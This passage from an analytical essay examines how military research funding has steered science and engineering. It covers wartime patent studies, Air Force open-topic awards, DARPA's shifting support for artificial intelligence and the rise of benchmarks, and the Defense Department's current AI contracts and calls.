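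A government may choose to help industries that are already doing well or badly, which makes the effect of its money hard to isolate. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in each country's total defence research budget, and assumed that each industry would receive its usual share. Wars and changes of government move the total, but the fortunes of a single industry, such as chemicals, hardly affect it. Aerospace always depends on defence much more than textiles does, so a rise in the total affects the two very differently.

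They found that 10% more government research money in an industry led companies there to spend about 5% more of their own the next year. For individual French firms, the increase was 1.2%. At both levels, the money increased private research rather than replacing it. For American states, ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reports that Gianluca Pallante and two colleagues found 1.1% to 1.4% more private spending for each 10% increase in military research money, using data from 1968 to 2017.

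These findings concern total spending. If an aerospace company spends more on research after the Pentagon does, it may be exploring new subjects or doing more of what the Pentagon wants, and spending records do not show which. The findings also do not apply to universities, because the government money went to companies. Moretti and colleagues also looked at government support for other institutions, including universities, and found no significant effect on what companies spent.

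Moretti and colleagues found that when government research money in an industry rose, the number of research workers there rose much more than their pay. They suggest that researchers may move easily from other industries or countries. If so, the gain in one industry was partly a loss elsewhere, which the study was not designed to detect. The result is tentative because the estimates for jobs in the international data become too imprecise to rely on under the method the study uses to separate cause from effect.

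#### Wartime contracts: direction

Gross and Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian-run agency that paid companies and universities to do research for the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in recent dollars. Gross and Sampat matched every patent that came out of them with the complete record of American patents. Some of the most common types of invention had been very rare before the war:

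| Type of invention | Share of patents from the wartime contracts | Share of all US patents, 1933–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and other directional radio | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Ammunition and explosives | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Electric lamp and discharge systems | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Acoustic systems | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The change outlasted the war. Gross and Sampat compared American and foreign patenting in each technology. Before the war, American patenting was neither gaining nor losing ground on foreign patenting in the technologies that later got contracts. By 1970, in the quarter of technologies with the most wartime funding, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting.

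They also found that where the contracts accounted for twice as large a share of an American county's patents in a technology, patenting in that technology was about 20% higher by 1960 and 30% higher by 1970, relative to its pre-war level. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes MIT and its wartime radar laboratory, inventors produced nearly 30 times as many electronics patents during the war as before it. The number then fell almost to its pre-war level, but by 1960 it had risen to ten times that level. The growth did not depend on further government money. New companies started up and others moved in, and they seem to have attracted each other.

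This is the clearest evidence that money for military research can redirect a country's inventors for decades. It supports the historians' claim that the effects outlast the grants, and it includes a comparison with countries and subjects that did not receive the money, which Forman and Leslie lacked. It has two weaknesses as evidence about steering.

The Second World War damaged laboratories in much of Europe and Japan, and the Allies barred occupied Germany and Japan from some military fields, including nuclear research, for several years. Both would widen the American lead in the technologies that had the most contracts, in any comparison that includes inventors from those countries.

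A relative gain also doesn't show whether research grew overall or shifted between fields. If electronics patents grew faster than farm machinery patents, engineers may have left farm machinery, or new engineers may have trained in electronics. Within a county, wartime money for one technology also slightly raised patenting in related ones, which suggests that research in those fields grew as well. The effect on more distant subjects, and on academic work that leads to papers instead of patents, is still an open question.

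#### Open and specified topics

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examines whether officials or companies should choose research topics. It compares two kinds of competition that an Air Force program ran at the same time to give research awards to small companies. Officials specified what they wanted in the conventional competitions, while companies proposed their own ideas in the open ones.

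Howell and colleagues compared applicants that narrowly won an award with applicants that narrowly lost in the same competition, since the two groups should be nearly alike except for the money. Companies that won open awards went on to more commercial innovation, and the military adopted more of their technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they created lock-in, a tendency for the program to depend on the same firms.

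Open competitions attract different companies, which alone could explain the result. Howell and colleagues found that openness still made a difference when they compared vaguer conventional topics with more specific ones, looked at companies that had applied to both kinds of competition, and compared the open awards with two other reformed programs that drew similar companies but kept specific topics.

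The study shows that letting applicants choose the topic changes what they produce, and that officials who specify the topic can get less for their money. It does not measure whether the companies moved to different subjects, or what they would have worked on without the Air Force.

The Air Force finding also concerns small companies, which can sell a product developed under an open award to civilians, while professors usually do not try to do this. By analogy, the finding still counts against relying too heavily on task orders at University Affiliated Research Centers, where a defence office normally defines the task. But a center's job is often to test a particular missile, and an open call would be poorly suited to that. The analogy is more useful for basic research, where the Department of Defense already runs both kinds of program. Its fellowship lets a professor choose the question,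 while its team awards are for listed topics, which is roughly how the Air Force competitions differed.

### The comparison that is missing

Nobody has compared academic researchers who received military money with similar researchers who received comparable amounts from a civilian agency. Kaiser measures an academic outcome and uses foreign universities for comparison, but links it to the military only through student numbers. Gross and Sampat study military funding and use foreign countries for comparison, but they measure patents rather than academic research.

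Someone could apply their method to papers, taking topics from journals published between 1930 and 1970 and using Office of Naval Research records to identify the ones the Navy funded. If American physicists or oceanographers turned toward those topics faster than foreign ones did, the difference would measure steering in a university subject for the first time. Counting authors as well as papers would test for displacement by showing whether the new specialists had come from other topics or were starting their careers. Such a study would probably understate the effect, because the American military also funded some European scientists in the 1950s and foreign physicists tended to follow whatever was exciting in the United States.

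The military's grant competitions could provide a more recent test of whether the money changed what researchers studied. A study could compare the papers that narrow winners and narrow losers published over the next ten years. The Air Force study worked because the program scored its applicants and set a cutoff. Program officers in the basic research offices use much more discretion, so many competitions have no cutoff.

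Among the centers, Howard University's may offer the best opportunity to test whether military money changes the direction of research. Three other universities applied to lead it and lost. If professors in the winning consortium moved toward autonomous systems over the next decade and professors at the losing universities did not, the center would be the likely reason, since the losing universities had wanted the work too. With only three losing universities, the comparison would be rough, and it is too early to make it.

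## Whether military money changed the direction of artificial intelligence

DARPA supplied most of the American money for artificial intelligence (AI) research from the 1960s through the 1990s, but it changed its terms almost completely over that time. At first it gave a few professors large sums and asked for little in return. By the end it set the tasks itself and measured the results every year. This change allows a comparison that is not possible in physics. If the terms of military funding steer research, and not only the amount, AI researchers should have worked differently before and after the change.

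### Large grants with few conditions

Artificial intelligence took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. Researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped to organise the workshop. But the military was already paying for some early work. Through the RAND Corporation, the Air Force funded a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine promised by the director of a military-funded laboratory.

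Military funding for AI grew after 1962, when DARPA, then called ARPA, opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider. The office funded AI at MIT, at what is now Carnegie Mellon and, after McCarthy moved there in 1963, at Stanford. MIT's Project MAC, whose main aim was to let many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Newell later wrote that support like this "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

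In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office supported well-connected groups without formal competition or specific deliverables. Its director, J. C. R. Licklider, had taught at MIT. He sent the university a great deal of government money, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. The agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

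Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI was the key to better command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and direct their forces. But his idea of AI ranged from theorem proving to computer graphics, so Minsky, McCarthy and Newell could regard their research as free of immediate applications. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of an enormous Cold War budget to their own obsessions. Minsky reportedly claimed that Defense Department money did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have.

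*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) draws on a book by Yarden Katz to argue that military patrons affected AI's idea of intelligence itself. In this account, AI researchers came to treat people as processors of information who show intelligence by solving abstract puzzles, an idea that adapts easily to military tasks such as recognising objects in surveillance images. The timing weakens this argument, because in 1955, seven years before DARPA opened its computing office, the Dartmouth organisers had already told the Rockefeller Foundation that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence described precisely enough.

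DARPA's influence on who did the research is easier to see. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute formed a top tier, with nine other universities well behind. The founders of the three university laboratories all favoured symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to rules people write. The Navy had paid for the best-known rival, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks, which learned from examples. No DARPA official seems to have favoured symbolic AI as a matter of policy, but the agency's choice of laboratories probably gave it a long advantage over neural networks.

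### The turn to military relevance

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Department of Defense's basic research to work with a direct military use. Haigh dates the legal restriction on DARPA to 1973, possibly referring to a later law.

In 1969, Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line. This made the spending visible to Congress, so Roberts had to show results. According to the National Research Council, the money for the three leading universities hardly fell, but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible products. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill attacked AI, and robotics in particular, in a report for Britain's science funding council, and a Pentagon panel soon raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics. This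 hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions.

Popular histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this, noting that the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This growth suggests that DARPA's new demands hurt a few famous laboratories while the field kept growing elsewhere. But joining a society costs little, so membership figures do not measure how much research anyone did.

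### Speech recognition and Strategic Computing

In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a program on understanding continuous speech. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers and a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the program had failed. The agency dropped a planned five-year follow-up.

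The program's most useful product came from an approach that most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon thought misguided. They assumed that a computer had to know something about English to transcribe it. Two doctoral students, James and Janet Baker, instead calculated which words were most probable, given the sounds and the words that usually appear together. Their method soon did better than its competitors, and they later founded Dragon Systems, which began selling continuous dictation software in 1997. The Bakers could try their approach because DARPA had specified the goal but left the method open.

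In 1983 the agency announced the Strategic Computing Program, for which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The program had three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. Industry received about 60% of the money. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI for the years that followed:

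| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research in AI ($ million) | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| Defense share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Applied research in AI ($ million) | 61.5 | 188.0 |
| Defense share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

The Department of Defense supplied 84% of all federal AI funding in both 1984 and 1988. Its funding for basic AI research rose from $32 million to $51 million, so the applied program did not replace basic research outright. But its applied funding rose from $57 million to $178 million, and a student who entered the field in 1988 was much more likely than one who entered in 1984 to find a place on a project aimed at a military product.

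The program also drew companies into expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a narrow problem, and into the expensive computers that ran them. Cheaper workstations soon destroyed the market for those computers, and contractors struggled to meet the program's milestones.

### How DARPA made a field take the same test

Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, had to overcome a reputation for hype. In a 1969 letter John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, had compared speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" whose elaborate systems taught nobody anything. The letter stopped most American work on the problem for years, according to Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's speech group. Jelinek's group had carried on, and answered Pierce by comparing rival methods on the same data with a fixed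 score. Wayne adopted the idea and made it a competition between research groups. It worked in roughly these steps:

1. DARPA defined a narrow task, such as turning recordings of read sentences into text.
2. Every team received the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its system.
3. The agency held back other recordings for the test, so that no team could prepare for them.
4. A computer program scored the results by a rule fixed in advance, such as the share of words that a system got wrong.
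5. The teams took the test at regular intervals, usually every year, and learned from each other's methods.

Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other sort of program could have won funding in the United States at the time. Wayne explained in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that DARPA was investing to make sure the Department of Defense would have the language technology it needed.

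This kind of test is now called a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that its score is the average error on the test items. The score is a good estimate of how a system will do on new items if the developers have not used the test items, the items are independent samples from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. Any broader conclusion needs further evidence. For example, a system that transcribes newspaper sentences read aloud in an office may fail on a battlefield radio. Whoever chooses the task therefore strongly influences what counts as progress. In these programs DARPA's managers chose it, although they agreed on the details of the evaluation with the researchers.

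Liberman reports that many researchers at first felt as if they had returned to kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily because the task and data were ready. The scores also showed gradual progress, which DARPA could use to justify stable funding for decades before anyone had a very successful product. A preview of a later article by Liberman and Wayne, published by AAAI, the main American society for AI research, credits DARPA's targets, multiyear funding and common tests with producing the core technology. Wayne was judging a program he had run, but the speech products do exist.

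The drawback was a narrower range of methods. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that every team quickly adopted whatever had done best, and that the approach may have reduced variety. Church, who had helped bring statistics back into language research, found that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s and that few lacked one a decade later. He had wanted only to make room for statistical work, but concluded that "there is no longer much room for anything else".

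#### What language researchers remember

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest evidence on how researchers experienced the change. It draws on interviews, held between November 2022 and May 2023, with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Senior researchers remembered an early period of "patient money", when DARPA funding came without deliverables or even a statement of work. They recalled that people judged each other's small demonstrations by eye, and that the field was small enough for everyone at a conference to know everyone else.

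One interviewee blamed the end of this period on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. The interviewee recalled that the agency had funded crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but that under Tether the attitude every year was "show me the metrics". The timing doesn't fully fit, because Wayne had begun testing speech systems 15 years earlier. Most likely, yearly scores spread from speech to other language programs, and Tether made them a more general condition of funding.

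The interviewees also offered explanations that have little to do with defence. Some credited the influx of methods from statistics and machine learning, and others thought the field had grown too large to judge work by reputation. The number of researchers publishing in its main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

They disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some regretted that ideas lost their funding if they scored badly at first. Their main example was neural networks, which stayed out of favour until about 2011. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together and helped the field give up elegant methods that worked badly. Nearly all of them thought that benchmarks were no longer sufficient, though many still found them necessary. One complained that the typical paper now had to aim for another 2% on a table of results.

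The sample probably understates the losses, because Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people who had published at least three papers and stayed in the field. Most were in North America, and all the academics worked at major research universities. A linguist who left in 2003 because DARPA would not fund unmeasured work would not have been interviewed.

#### Neural networks and the same scores

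Benchmarks later helped neural networks displace competing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that several of these methods faded quickly after about 2014, partly because deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, reliably scores better when researchers add more data and computing power. When good publications require a record score, improving a proven method is the safest choice.

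Researchers who study document search had used shared tests since the 1960s, and IBM had applied the idea to speech before DARPA took it up. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that DARPA contributed the authority and money to make these tests normal across AI. This is the clearest case in AI of a military funder changing how a whole field works. It is a weaker case of military needs changing what the field studies, because transcription and translation have large civilian markets. A civilian agency that had to convince the same sceptics might well have done the same.

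### What the Department asked AI researchers for

Widder and colleagues studied the Department of Defense's calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the federal grants website, of which 9,292 came from the department. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents, published between late 2007 and late 2023. They built a search tool for the collection, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programs from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They then read selected documents closely to interpret what officials hoped for, but did not count how often each kind of statement occurs.

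They followed three series, all of which the Department classifies as basic research: the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, the Vannevar Bush fellowship, and the Minerva initiative, which funds social science.

#### Battlefield uses in basic research

Officials often named military uses in calls for basic research. Besides the Army call on laser sensing and artillery, Widder and colleagues found a basic research call for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of combat devices, with a route to additional money for applied work. In the neuroscience section of the Bush fellowship, officials in 2016 wanted devices that connect brains to machines partly to help people recover from brain injuries, but by 2024 they wanted them to connect soldiers with AI systems.

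Many calls also followed a pattern that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". Officials praised a method, pointed out that it broke down in realistic conditions, and asked for research to fix it. In a 2011 call they complained that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. In 2021 they praised the "dramatic success" of computers that learn chess and Go by trial and error, but doubted that the method would work on practical problems. A professor can do good basic research on such a gap, but officials steer the research by choosing which gaps to address.

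#### Methods that arrived late

The officials mostly followed the universities and companies in their choice of methods. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable, was prominent in the team awards in the late 2000s. Network science and big data replaced it around 2012, and AI later became the main theme. One revision of a 2013 Minerva call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time. A 2024 call dealt entirely with generative adversarial networks, a method introduced ten years earlier in which two neural networks train against each other.

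Deep learning is the most striking case. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, officials wrote of its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it, although it had by then dominated research on speech and images for about five years. From about 2020, officials treated AI as inevitable but still listed much the same weaknesses. One 2020 call cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, though such cars were still in limited trials.

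The ban on deep learning is hard to judge. Deep learning had real weaknesses, and a funder that refuses to pay for the most popular method keeps research on other methods going.

#### The same aims over twelve years

DARPA's own calls for research were more consistent over time. Widder and colleagues found 101 DARPA documents in the collection from 2010 to 2023 that mention AI, and discussed those that describe battlefield uses. In 2010 the agency wanted a smart camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and report them by text message. In 2022 it again wanted machines to recognise objects and patterns of behaviour in images and video, this time working with a human analyst. Another 2022 program combined machine learning with logical rules, because officials thought that learning alone could not support highly autonomous systems.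 Most AI researchers had moved away from such combinations years earlier.

The Department of Defense supplied the problems fairly consistently but took most of its methods from the wider AI field. The main exception is DARPA's interest in combining learning with rules, where the agency probably funded researchers who would have found little money elsewhere.

#### Calls are not awards

The study does not show who received money or what they did with it. A professor may win an award with a proposal that barely mentions the battlefield. Program officers can also fund an unusual method under a broad call for years before its name appears in a document, so a method's late appearance in the calls does not prove that the money came late. The article also argues openly against military research. Two of its three authors, Widder and Gururaja, worked on the interview study too, so the two studies are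 less independent than they look.

Researchers could test this finding with the nearly 37,000 calls from other federal agencies that Widder and colleagues collected but set aside. They could record when deep learning and other methods first appeared in calls from the National Science Foundation and compare those dates with those in military calls. If civilian officials were equally late, the delay would be weak evidence of anything specific to the military.

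### AI inside the centers

The Army created the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies in 1999, with a five-year contract worth $45 million. It wanted AI researchers to work with people from the film and video game industries on training that soldiers would find convincing. The institute became known for virtual humans, computer characters that listen, talk and show emotion.

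In one of its early systems, a trainee played a lieutenant in a Bosnian village where an Army vehicle had collided with a civilian car and injured a boy. Another unit urgently needed the lieutenant's platoon, and the trainee had to decide what to do by talking to a virtual sergeant. The researchers had to make a computer follow a spoken conversation and develop a theory of how a character's goals produce its emotions. Both were academic problems, and the researchers published on them like other computer scientists. The Army had chosen the setting, but the same problems arise for a virtual tutor or nurse.

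The institute later used DARPA money to build Ellie, a virtual interviewer that looks for signs of depression and post-traumatic stress in a person's face and voice. In a 2014 experiment, people disclosed more to Ellie when they believed no human was controlling it. Other researchers there developed the Light Stage, a sphere of lamps that records how a face reflects light, which film studios have used to create digital actors.

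The institute is some miles from the main campus and has its own staff, but some of its researchers also teach at the university and supervise doctoral students. It therefore falls between MIT's soldier institute, which professors run, and the engineering laboratory at Johns Hopkins in how closely it is tied to its university. It received $94.6 million from the Department in fiscal 2024, about ten times the yearly average of its first contract, without adjusting for inflation. The Army probably enlarged the study of virtual humans far more than it displaced other research, since few other sponsors would have paid for an institute on the subject. The Army also gave the subject a military theme for 25 years.

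Other centers do AI work that is much closer to weapons. In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The Johns Hopkins laboratory provided the simulation and ran the matches. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin and Georgia Tech's center. Heron Systems, a small company, won and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nothing.

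This applied Wayne's method to air combat, with one task, a shared simulator and a fixed score. The Johns Hopkins laboratory served as referee, a job that suits a center well because a referee sees every competitor's work and the laboratory may not bid against those companies for production contracts. Howard University's center, whose tasks include estimating how far to trust an autonomous system, could take on a similar role.

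Nobody publishes how much of each center's money goes to AI, and the federal survey does not sort the money by subject.

### Where the influence lies in 2026

No defence agency can dominate AI today as DARPA did in 1965, because companies now build the leading models, mostly with money from investors and customers. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October 2025 that it would spend at least $91 billion that year on buildings and equipment, most of it for computing. The Department of Defense's basic research account for fiscal 2026 is $2.40 billion, which covers sciences from oceanography to mathematics.

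The Department buys from these companies directly. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop national security uses for its models, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts of the same size. At their maximum value, the four contracts would total about half of what the federal survey shows for all fifteen UARCs in a year. Maximum values can mislead, however. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the potential value of the Department's AI spending rose 16-fold between 2022 and 2023, to $4.3 billion, while Widder and colleagues report that the spending nearly tripled.

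As a customer, the Department can decide what a model does for an intelligence analyst or a supply officer. It has much less say over how the company designs the model, because most of the company's customers are civilians. The companies have also become more willing to do military work. They once kept it as quiet as they could, but Google has announced a collaboration with Lockheed Martin, and Microsoft and Meta have signed agreements with defence firms. Protest has moved with the work from universities to companies. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company not to renew a contract to analyse drone video, which was probably the closest recent equivalent of the 1969 campaign against MIT's missile laboratory.

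University researchers now depend on the companies in something like the way they once depended on DARPA. Several people interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that academics could no longer afford to build large systems and had to work on top of models they could not reproduce. In 2021, 47% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model that Google had released three years earlier. A paper can cite a model without using it, but only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year. Google had not funded most of those researchers or asked them for anything, but they organised their work around BERT because it was so useful.

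Defence money probably matters most now where companies see little profit. Church and Hestness mention that funding agencies have encouraged work on languages with little recorded speech or text, and on systems that must cope with a language chosen at short notice. This work is valuable to an army that may deploy anywhere, but of less interest to a company selling dictation software. The same applies to robots that must work without a network connection, guarantees about how a system will behave, and independent tests of what companies offer. The Department may still be the main source of money for professors who work on these subjects, while those who work on chatbots have several others.

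The Department also still gets people from universities. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship includes training students for the defence workforce among its aims. A doctoral student who spends five years on a defence grant working on a company's published model may add little to the technology, but can then take a job at the Johns Hopkins laboratory.
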